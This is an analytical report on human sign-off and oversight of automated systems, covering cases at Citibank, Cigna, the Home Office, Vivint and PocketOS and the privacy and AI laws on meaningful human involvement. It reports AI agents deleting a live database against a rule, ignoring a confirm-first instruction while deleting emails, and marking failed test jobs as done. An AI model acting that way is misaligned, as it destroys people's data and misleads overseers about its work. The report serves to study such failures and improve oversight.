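Reports of failures in live systems show how approval gates and limits work outside tests. Three of the cases here concern human sign-off on a Citibank payment, claim denials at the insurer Cigna, and casework recommendations at the UK Home Office. None of the three is known to have involved AI, but in each, people approved what software had prepared. Two more recent cases, at Vivint and PocketOS, concern agents built on language models.

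### Three approvals at Citibank

On 11 August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics firm Revlon, but it sent about $894 million. The payment went through an ordinary loan system with no AI.

According to the trial court's ruling of February 2021, Revlon was rearranging its loan, and the easiest way to pay the interest was to enter a full repayment of the loan in the software, then redirect the principal to a "wash account" inside the bank. The bank's manual required staff to change three settings for this, labelled PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND, but they changed only PRINCIPAL.

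Citibank required three people to handle such a payment: one to enter it, a second to check it, and a senior manager to approve it. All three wrongly believed that the PRINCIPAL setting was enough to send the principal to the wash account. The manager did look at the setting, and wrote that the principal was going to that account.

Three reviewers who each catch 80% of errors would together miss only 0.8% if their mistakes were independent. When all three have learned the same wrong rule, they catch no more errors than one would.

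The software also displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning didn't give the amount, and staff expected some money to leave because they were paying interest. A message that included the $894 million figure would have alerted someone who knew nothing about the three settings. An approval screen for refunds could likewise show the effects of approval, including the change to the customer's status, instead of the settings that cause them.

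Citibank's staff discovered the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million. The payments matched Revlon's debt to the penny, so they looked like an early repayment. The trial court let the lenders keep the money. An appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022 because the debt was not yet due and the transfer was unusual enough to put the lenders on notice of a mistake, according to Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022). By December 2022, 28 months after the transfer, Citibank had settled with all ten lenders, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

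This is the best-sourced of the five cases. The trial judge heard testimony from the people involved and had their emails, and the appeal was about who should keep the money, not how the mistake happened. The case can't show how often three-person approval fails, because the payments it stopped never reached a court.

### Denials signed in batches at Cigna

Cigna's reviewers had almost nothing to look at. When a doctor bills Cigna for certain tests, software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the test with a list of diagnoses that justify it. Cigna pays if the codes match and otherwise sends the claim to one of its own doctors for denial.

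In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 claims would take 100 hours. At two minutes each, the time the retailer's staff spend on a flagged refund, they would take 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months.

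The average is low because the doctors signed denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patients' records. A doctor who hasn't seen the records can reject the software's recommendation but has no information that would give her a reason to.

Batch signing also changed which claims were worth denying. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reading the file, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay for an inexpensive test. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. Its staff estimated that it would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Cigna added the test. A full review of each claim could have cost more than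 the $135 saved by denying it.

Errors could surface only if someone appealed. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a bill for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would never be reviewed on appeal, so Cigna couldn't use the number of successful appeals to estimate how many denials were wrong.

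Cigna (2023) replied that the reporting misrepresented a simple process that speeds up payments, and that the software is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Nothing in ProPublica's account contradicts the claim about AI. The software applies a fixed list, which makes it a business rule. But it is still an algorithm in the ordinary sense of a fixed procedure that a computer follows, and ProPublica uses the word in that sense.

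In a longer list of facts, Cigna adds that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. It also says that nobody goes without care because the check comes after treatment, and that doctors in its network should not bill the patient for a denied test. These facts limit the harm, but they don't answer the criticism of the review, because no Cigna doctor reviewed the 94% and the dispute is about the other 6%.

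Cigna says its medical directors review the claims where codes don't match, but Alan Muney, the former executive who helped create the system, told ProPublica that PxDx denials are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". ProPublica's figures come from an internal spreadsheet that listed each doctor's cases, and former doctors confirmed that the figures counted denials. One doctor had 121,000 denials in two months. Cigna declined to answer detailed questions about the numbers, and its list of facts gives no other figure for the time spent per claim. The evidence for very fast sign-off is therefore good, though most of the witnesses are anonymous. It is not known how many of the denials were wrong.

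### When rejecting takes more effort than accepting

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) software searches immigration records and recommends which action a caseworker should consider next. The caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation using buttons whose design is in dispute.

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom-of-information requests. The group objects that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. It argues that officials with a backlog of cases will find it easier to accept recommendations than to examine them.

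The Home Office's user guides require staff who reject a recommendation to tick a reason from a list, and to write one only if they choose "reason not listed". Ticking a reason takes seconds, but the caseworker must have one she could defend, whereas she can accept a recommendation without one. This is a mild version of the incentive to approve that Sterz and colleagues warned about.

The Home Office's answer appears in the *Decision notice* (2024) of the ICO, the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information. The Home Office described IPIC as a set of business rules that is "not trained", meaning it isn't a machine-learning model, although Privacy International calls it an AI tool. The Home Office said it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. It also said that accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the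 action, because a member of staff must still enter it in the main casework system.

That second step could be a safeguard if the person who enters the action looks at the case again, since she may catch a mistake. If she only copies an accepted recommendation from one program into another, the step adds work but no judgement. It is unclear from the Home Office's description which of these happens.

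The Home Office also checks its data and rules every year by drawing a random sample from a feature or a rule. This can show that a rule picks out the wrong people, but it wouldn't show whether caseworkers read the recommendations, because a rule can work as designed while staff accept its occasional mistakes without looking.

The regulator accepted the Home Office's account, but it was ruling on whether the department could withhold parts of the documents and did not decide whether the department's oversight works. The notice is therefore reliable evidence of what the Home Office says about IPIC, but weaker evidence of what caseworkers do.

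IPIC also differs from the other cases because nobody has traced a particular wrong action to the design of its buttons. Privacy International points to thousands of people whose immigration records showed the wrong name, photograph or status, and argues that such errors could lead to wrong recommendations. That risk is plausible, but no resulting failure has been documented. The Home Office could test the objection to the button design with little effort by asking a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers to tick a reason for acceptances too, then comparing how many recommendations each group rejects.

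### Surveys that went unsent

Vivint, an American home-security company, runs a customer-service agent on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product. According to Salesforce, the agent went live to select customers in June 2025 and handles troubleshooting, payments, appointments and shipments. It reportedly had instructions to send customers a satisfaction survey but sometimes didn't, for no known reason. Vivint and Salesforce then reportedly added fixed triggers to send the surveys.

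The fix in effect hands the job of sending the survey from the model to a trigger that fires whenever a conversation closes. As long as the trigger works, it will send the survey every time, even to a customer whose alarm failed during a burglary, unless someone thinks to write an exception.

This omission would be easy to miss. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations a week and 20% of customers who get a survey answer it. The company expects 200 answers. If the agent fails to send one survey in ten, the expected number falls to 180, but even when every survey is sent, chance would produce 180 or fewer answers in about one week out of 16. A manager who saw 180 would probably assume that customers were busy. Comparing closed conversations with surveys sent would reveal the 100 missing surveys in the first week.

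The account of the survey failure at Vivint is poorly sourced. It usually traces back to a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, on Salesforce executives' declining trust in language models. The consultancy Cygnus Alpha writes that Vivint uses Agentforce to support 2.5 million customers, but a consultant's blog adds little independent evidence. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* summarises the same report without mentioning Vivint. The survey failure is a believable example of how an agent can fail, but it is not an established incident.

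Salesforce's general position is better documented, and it fits the story. The Decoder quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive at the company, as saying that "we all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago", and reports that she blamed the models' randomness and tendency to ignore some instructions. A spokesperson denied that the company was backing away from LLMs. Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* reports that Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, said models' ability to reason consistently can waver as workflows become more complex. Salesforce therefore uses models for conversation and fixed logic for steps that a company needs done the same way every time. Although Salesforce also sells the fixed logic, it has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of its main AI product.

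Kustomer, which makes customer-service software, published a review of a similar fault. In January 2026 some satisfaction surveys did not go out, and Kustomer (2026) reported on its status page that it had released a fix and was still sending the missed ones. The review, posted on 4 February, also covers chats and calls that failed to reach support staff, which Kustomer attributed to a recent change in its "assistant service". It is unclear whether that service used a language model, so this can't count as an AI failure. The review dates the fault to January 2024, which is presumably a mistake.

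Kustomer could resend the surveys, so it had some way to tell which ones were missing. A company whose agent skips a step may have no list of the cases affected.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, which quotes a post by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it came across a login that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took one command and nine seconds, and the volume held both the live data and the backups.

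This accident involved infrastructure, not an order, a refund or a customer's request in an ERP or CRM system. The agent had powers that few companies would give a refund agent.

People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent deleted PocketOS's volume through Railway's programming interface, which is meant for software, and deletions there took effect immediately and without confirmation. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

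The agent also had written instructions. In its explanation afterwards, it cited a rule against destructive commands and admitted guessing that the deletion would affect only the test environment. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, quotes the rule, which covers "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. The agent treated the rule as one it had broken, but a rule that names one kind of command gives weak protection against other kinds.

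An agent can fail to follow even a clearly worded instruction. ICAEW also describes how Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it delete emails from her inbox until she switched off her computer. The agent had worked as intended on a small practice inbox. Yue said it lost the instruction because her real inbox was so large. An approval gate, like a spending cap, should therefore not depend only on instructions given to the model.

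The deletion was noticed immediately because PocketOS stopped working. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in an incident monitor, reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. The entry, whose text is AI-generated, also reports "significant data loss", but ITPro reports that Railway recovered the data. Both could be true if customers lost access to bookings for a day or more, but someone who read only the OECD entry would think the records were permanently lost.

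The account of how the data was deleted is credible because Crane and Railway agree on it. Crane partly blamed Railway, so Railway had reason to dispute an unfair charge, but it confirmed that its programming interface deleted data immediately with no way to undo it. The agent's reasons are less certain because its "confession" is text that a model wrote when asked to explain itself, and models' accounts of their own work can differ from the logs.

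Companies that use ERP and CRM software can learn most from the difference between Railway's two ways of deleting data. An ERP may require an employee to confirm the deletion of a supplier and then keep the record in a recycle bin, while the interface that an agent uses deletes it immediately. An administrator can check for this difference by deleting a record both ways in a copy of the system. The administrator can also check whether the agent has access to credentials for other systems, since the PocketOS agent used a login with more permissions than its task required.

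Backups are less useful for embedded actions than they were for PocketOS. Restoring last night's copy of an ERP to undo one wrong refund would also erase every correct order entered since then. A wrong customer status can also go unnoticed for weeks, whereas PocketOS knew within seconds that it had a problem.

### What a count of incidents can measure

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), the largest recent count of such cases, opens with the example of PocketOS. Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They prompted Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 incidents as relevant to companies, and in 188 of these an AI system did damage with no attacker involved.

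Both work for Cyera, which sells data-security products. Their article recommends that companies apply to agents the kinds of data controls that security firms sell, and it asserts that its recommended controls would have prevented most of the 344 cases. They did not test this. An interest of this kind doesn't make the count wrong, but it is a reason to check it, and the numbers don't fit together. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 instead of 188. Some incidents may belong to two categories, although the article doesn't say so. The text and the chart also divide the 137 cases of "real-world damage" differently:

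| Type of damage | In the text | In the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 | 69 |
| Disrupted service | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption of records | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

The categories are also broad. Disrupted service includes robotaxis that froze in traffic, which has little to do with business software.

It can also be difficult to decide whether AI caused an incident. Halamish and Tokarev describe an outage of about 13 hours at Amazon's cloud business after an internal agent chose to delete and rebuild part of a live system. According to ICAEW, Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person typing the commands. Both accounts may be accurate, since an agent took the action and excessive permissions allowed it. Whether the outage counts as an AI failure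 therefore depends on the definition used.

Even a perfect count would not give a failure rate. Dividing 188 by 7,246 gives the share of reported incidents that fit one description, 2.6%. A failure rate is the number of harmful actions divided by all the actions that agents took, including the vast majority that nobody reported because nothing went wrong. If agents take N actions, a share e of them do harm, and a share q of the harmful ones become public, the number of reports is N × e × q. If 1% of harmful actions become public, for example, 188 reports imply 18,800 harmful actions. That would be 0.19% of 10 million actions or 0.0019% of a billion, and the total number of actions cannot be worked out from the count.

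The trend over time is equally hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to companies letting coding agents work unattended, which is a reasonable explanation. However, more agents doing more work would also raise the count, even if each action were as safe as before. Greater press interest would raise it too, by making people more likely to report failures.

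The reported cases are more useful as a list of ways agents can fail than as a count. A few well-described cases are enough to establish that an agent with a powerful login and no confirmation step can delete a live database. Halamish and Tokarev's first recommendation, to require approval before irreversible actions, is therefore sound, however many deletions there have been.

### Why quiet errors go unreported

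Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their data over-represent dramatic incidents and almost certainly undercount those that leave no trace. A failure enters such a count only if someone notices it, connects it to an AI system and makes it public. The table gives invented but plausible chances for a deleted database and for a mistaken refund like the $84 one.

| Hurdle | Deleted database | Mistaken refund |
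|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 100% | 10% |
| Someone traces it to the agent | 90% | 50% |
| Someone makes it public | 5% | 1% |
| All three | 4.5% | 0.05% |

With these figures, a deletion is 90 times as likely to become public as a mistaken refund. Halamish and Tokarev's text lists 65 deletions and 23 cases of hidden corruption, such as invented records that passed for real data. If a deletion were also 90 times as likely to become public as a case of hidden corruption, hidden corruption would be about 32 times as common as deletion, though it is only about a third as common in the count. The true ratio is unknown, so a company can't use the count to decide which kind of failure to worry about most.

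Errors inside business software are less likely to be noticed, traced to a model and made public. An overpaid customer is unlikely to complain, and if somebody else finds the error, the log may show only "system" or a service account. An accounts clerk will correct the entry without asking whether a model or a rule produced it. The company then has little to gain from announcing the error, because nobody outside the mail-order company is waiting for an explanation of one refund, whereas a founder whose customers can't open their bookings has to explain what happened.

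Differences in where people report faults could also make coding agents look more dangerous than agents in finance or customer service, even if they are not. Several of Halamish and Tokarev's examples come from GitHub, where programmers discuss faults in public. A company with a faulty ERP agent would more likely send a private support request to the vendor.

The sign-off cases also became public in unusual ways. Outsiders learned the details of Citibank's approval process because lenders kept about $500 million and the dispute went to trial. Cigna's figures came from internal records, and IPIC's user guides came from persistent requests under a law that doesn't apply to private companies. If a reviewer at a retailer approved 20 wrong refunds a day, there would probably be no lawsuit, leak or disclosure to make it public.

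In the simulated business systems, by contrast, the agent marked the job as done at the end of most failed attempts. Those tests can't show how often silent failures happen in live companies either, but they make it unlikely that such failures are as rare as the public reports suggest.

Halamish and Tokarev expect failures to become subtler as agents improve, with fewer crude deletions and more hidden data corruption. If they are right, public incidents could become less common even as the number of wrong records rises.

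## Legal tests of human involvement

A doctor signed every denial at Cigna, so formally a person made each decision. Because several laws protect people from decisions made by machines, courts and regulators have to determine whether such a signature counts as a human decision. This is hardest when software scores people, because the score can determine the outcome before anyone reviews the case.

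### When the score is the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

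The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR seems to leave a loophole. If one company calculates a score and another acts on it, each can deny having made an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA is a German company that predicts whether people will repay loans and supplies the predictions to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but citing trade secrecy, it refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. She complained to the regulator in the state of Hesse in October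 2018, lost, and appealed to a German court. That court asked the EU Court whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

The EU Court held that SCHUFA's scoring was itself an automated decision. "Decision" is a broad term that can include the result of a calculation, and SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The score affected OQ significantly because lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. SCHUFA's scoring is therefore unlawful, even if no one complains, unless one of the exceptions applies.

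The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain OQ's score, because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The Court did not specify how heavily someone must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. The case also involved two separate companies. When a single employer both runs the scoring software and rejects the applicant, it is clearly responsible, and the dispute is usually about whether its employee really reviewed the case.

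### More than a token gesture

The UK kept the EU's wording after Brexit but replaced it on 5 February 2026, the date Leiu (2026) gives in *Automated decision-making*. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO regards this as a clarification because it had long held that the old Article 22 still applied to decisions a human merely rubber-stamped.

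The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what makes human involvement "meaningful". The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant information into account. The reviewer should do this for every person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the software does not count as involvement either, because it happens long before any decision about a person.

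The Dutch regulator's consultation on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decision-making warned that working conditions such as time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome of a review, according to Privacy-Web's *Consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming*.

In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, the ICO found that most employers it dealt with thought their tools only supported decisions, while the evidence indicated that the tools were making them. In the ICO's case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. A manager is trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicks the button herself, so one hiring round can contain both human and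 automated decisions.

The largest recent penalty concerned a change to a status field, the deactivation of Uber drivers' accounts. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 because software had deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, which cut off drivers' income, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* from the EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's privacy regulators. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The regulator's finding doesn't depend on whether the software used a language model or a simple rule about ratings.

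### California's narrower rule

California regulates "automated decisionmaking technology" (ADMT) when a business uses it for significant decisions such as hiring and lending. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the final definition, which covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business escapes it if a human reviewer

- knows how to interpret and use the output,
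- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

An earlier version, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology whose output was "a key factor" in a human decision. SHRM's *What is ADMT*, a guide for personnel managers, quotes the draft's example of a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. The provision would have covered much the same reliance as SCHUFA did, however carefully the reviewer worked. The agency dropped it after heavy criticism.

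The remaining definition gives companies a reason to put a capable person in charge. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review describe "human involvement" as a way to avoid the other duties, and expect relatively senior staff to do the reviewing. The same incentive could also lead a company to give a junior employee a training certificate and have them approve the AI's decisions by clicking a button.

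### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies a system by its purpose rather than by who made a particular decision. If the purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the duties apply no matter how carefully people review the output.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the software vendor, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, draws on Article 14 to help explain the purpose of human intervention under the GDPR.

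Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months may be too short for business records, since a wrong customer status can go unquestioned for longer.

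Article 14 mentions automation bias, which is unusual in a law, but awareness is a weak remedy because, as Parasuraman and Manzey found, the bias persists even after training. A vendor that adds an on-screen warning takes a step towards complying with Article 14, but the warning won't necessarily improve anyone's judgement.

Most automation in ERP, CRM and ticketing software falls outside the high-risk list:

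| Business use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Filtering or ranking job applications | Yes |
| Deciding on promotion or dismissal, or allocating work by personal traits or behaviour | Yes |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes, except to detect financial fraud |
| Scoring a corporate customer's creditworthiness | No, because the list covers people |
| Matching invoices to purchase orders, or routing support tickets | Normally no |

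The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so a vendor can't rely on it for software that ranks job applicants by their predicted performance.

### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by safety legislation. "Products" here means goods such as machinery, so the later date doesn't apply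 to recruitment software merely because the model sits inside a larger program.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as interpreted in SCHUFA | In force |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California's ADMT duties | Begin on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Begin on 2 December 2027 for recruitment and credit scoring |

California's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have another year to comply with the ADMT part, according to *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) from the CPPA, the state's privacy agency. The UK law is in force, but the ICO's detailed interpretation of it is still a draft. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the ICO is keeping its earlier guidance available until it finishes the new version. On 13 November,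 the ICO still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

### Three hundred applications an hour

Suppose the large retailer has an AI model that reads job applications and ranks them. A recruiter processes 300 an hour, an average of 12 seconds each, but he spends a minute on each of the top 40 and under five seconds on each of the other 260. For those 260, he sees a low score and clicks "reject". He is well trained and may overrule the ranking at any time, and the audit log records his name on all 300 decisions.

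| Rules | The 40 he reads | The 260 he glances at | What follows for the 260 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably human decisions | Probably solely automated | Unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK | Meaningful involvement | Solely automated, as in the ICO's case study | Lawful with safeguards, and with tighter limits on sensitive data such as health |
| California, from January 2027 | Human involvement, if he weighs the CV as well as the score | Probably no human involvement | Applicants gain rights to information and to opt out, with exceptions |
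| AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk use | High-risk use | The vendor's and retailer's duties cover all 300 |

Under all three privacy laws, the 260 rejections still count as automated because he didn't use his authority or training. The laws differ in the consequences. The EU forbids automated decisions unless an exception applies. The UK has moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The retailer must tell British applicants about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

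These safeguards may take the retailer much less time than real review. Spending two minutes on each of the 300 applications would take ten hours. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal. If the same share of the 260 rejected applicants challenged the result, the recruiter would have 13 cases, which would take just over three hours at 15 minutes each. The ICO accepts either approach, but if the retailer relied on the safeguards, no person would consider the other 247 applications.

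It is also hard to prove how strongly he relies on the score. In SCHUFA, the high refusal rate among people with low scores was persuasive evidence of reliance. But if the 300 applicants are competing for five jobs, the retailer must reject at least 98% of them even if he ignores the ranking. A better test would hide the scores for a random half of the applications. If he advances several low-ranked applicants when he can't see their scores and none when he can, the score is determining the outcome. The log's timestamps would also help, although none of these laws sets a minimum review time.

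### Actions that fall outside

None of these tests would apply to the mail-order company's $84 refund. It concerns a person, but its effect on her is too small to resemble losing a job or a loan. Most ticket routing, stock adjustments and invoice matching fall even further outside the tests. A mistaken $75,000 payment to a corporate supplier could do far more damage than many hiring decisions, but it involves no significant decision about an individual.

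The customer's "billing review" status comes closer to being a significant decision, because it stops her from paying by invoice. The ICO's draft excludes simple rules that people have set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, because the software makes no judgement of its own. The company's fixed rule is probably excluded for the same reason. If a model instead analysed customers' payment history to choose which ones to place under review, it would be assessing their reliability, and placing them under review could be a significant decision if it cut off credit they needed.

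Other duties still apply to records that fall outside these tests. For example, the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate, so a wrong status can break the law even if it isn't an automated decision under Article 22. Regulators are still working out how to treat agents. The ICO set a deadline of 20 November for evidence on agents' security, logging and legal responsibility, which will inform a statutory code, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

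### Real review or more paperwork?

The argument that such rules force real review depends on their details. The UK draft requires a reviewer to consider each person before the decision takes effect, with the relevant information and the power to change the result. A company that followed this requirement would have to hire more recruiters or admit that its software makes the decisions. If the fine against Uber survives the appeal, it gives large companies a strong financial reason to do one or the other. The ICO's findings also suggest that a regulator that examines actual practice can tell when an employer has described it inaccurately.

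Those findings also support the opposite argument. European law had treated rubber-stamping as inadequate for years, but employers were still doing it. The ICO's own *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". Enforcement is slow. The fine came four years after the last of the events at Uber, and OQ waited five years for the EU Court's answer. California removed a requirement for businesses to evaluate the need for human involvement in their risk assessments, according to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. Training records and job descriptions are easy to produce, and they can give the false assurance that Green warned about.

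The rules also favour the approval gate over other forms of oversight. By rechecking a random sample of rejections every week, the retailer could find a fault in the model that no individual reviewer would notice, but under the UK draft this wouldn't count as human involvement in the decisions outside the sample. Review by a tired recruiter who opened every application might count, even if he found no errors.

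The tests are therefore likely to work best against the most obvious cases, such as five-second rejections. They are much less effective when a recruiter spends two minutes on an application and then follows the score anyway. None of them requires the company to measure how many wrong rejections its reviewers catch. A regulator could ask for that figure. The retailer could estimate it by giving some strong test applications falsely low scores and counting how many the recruiter approves anyway.
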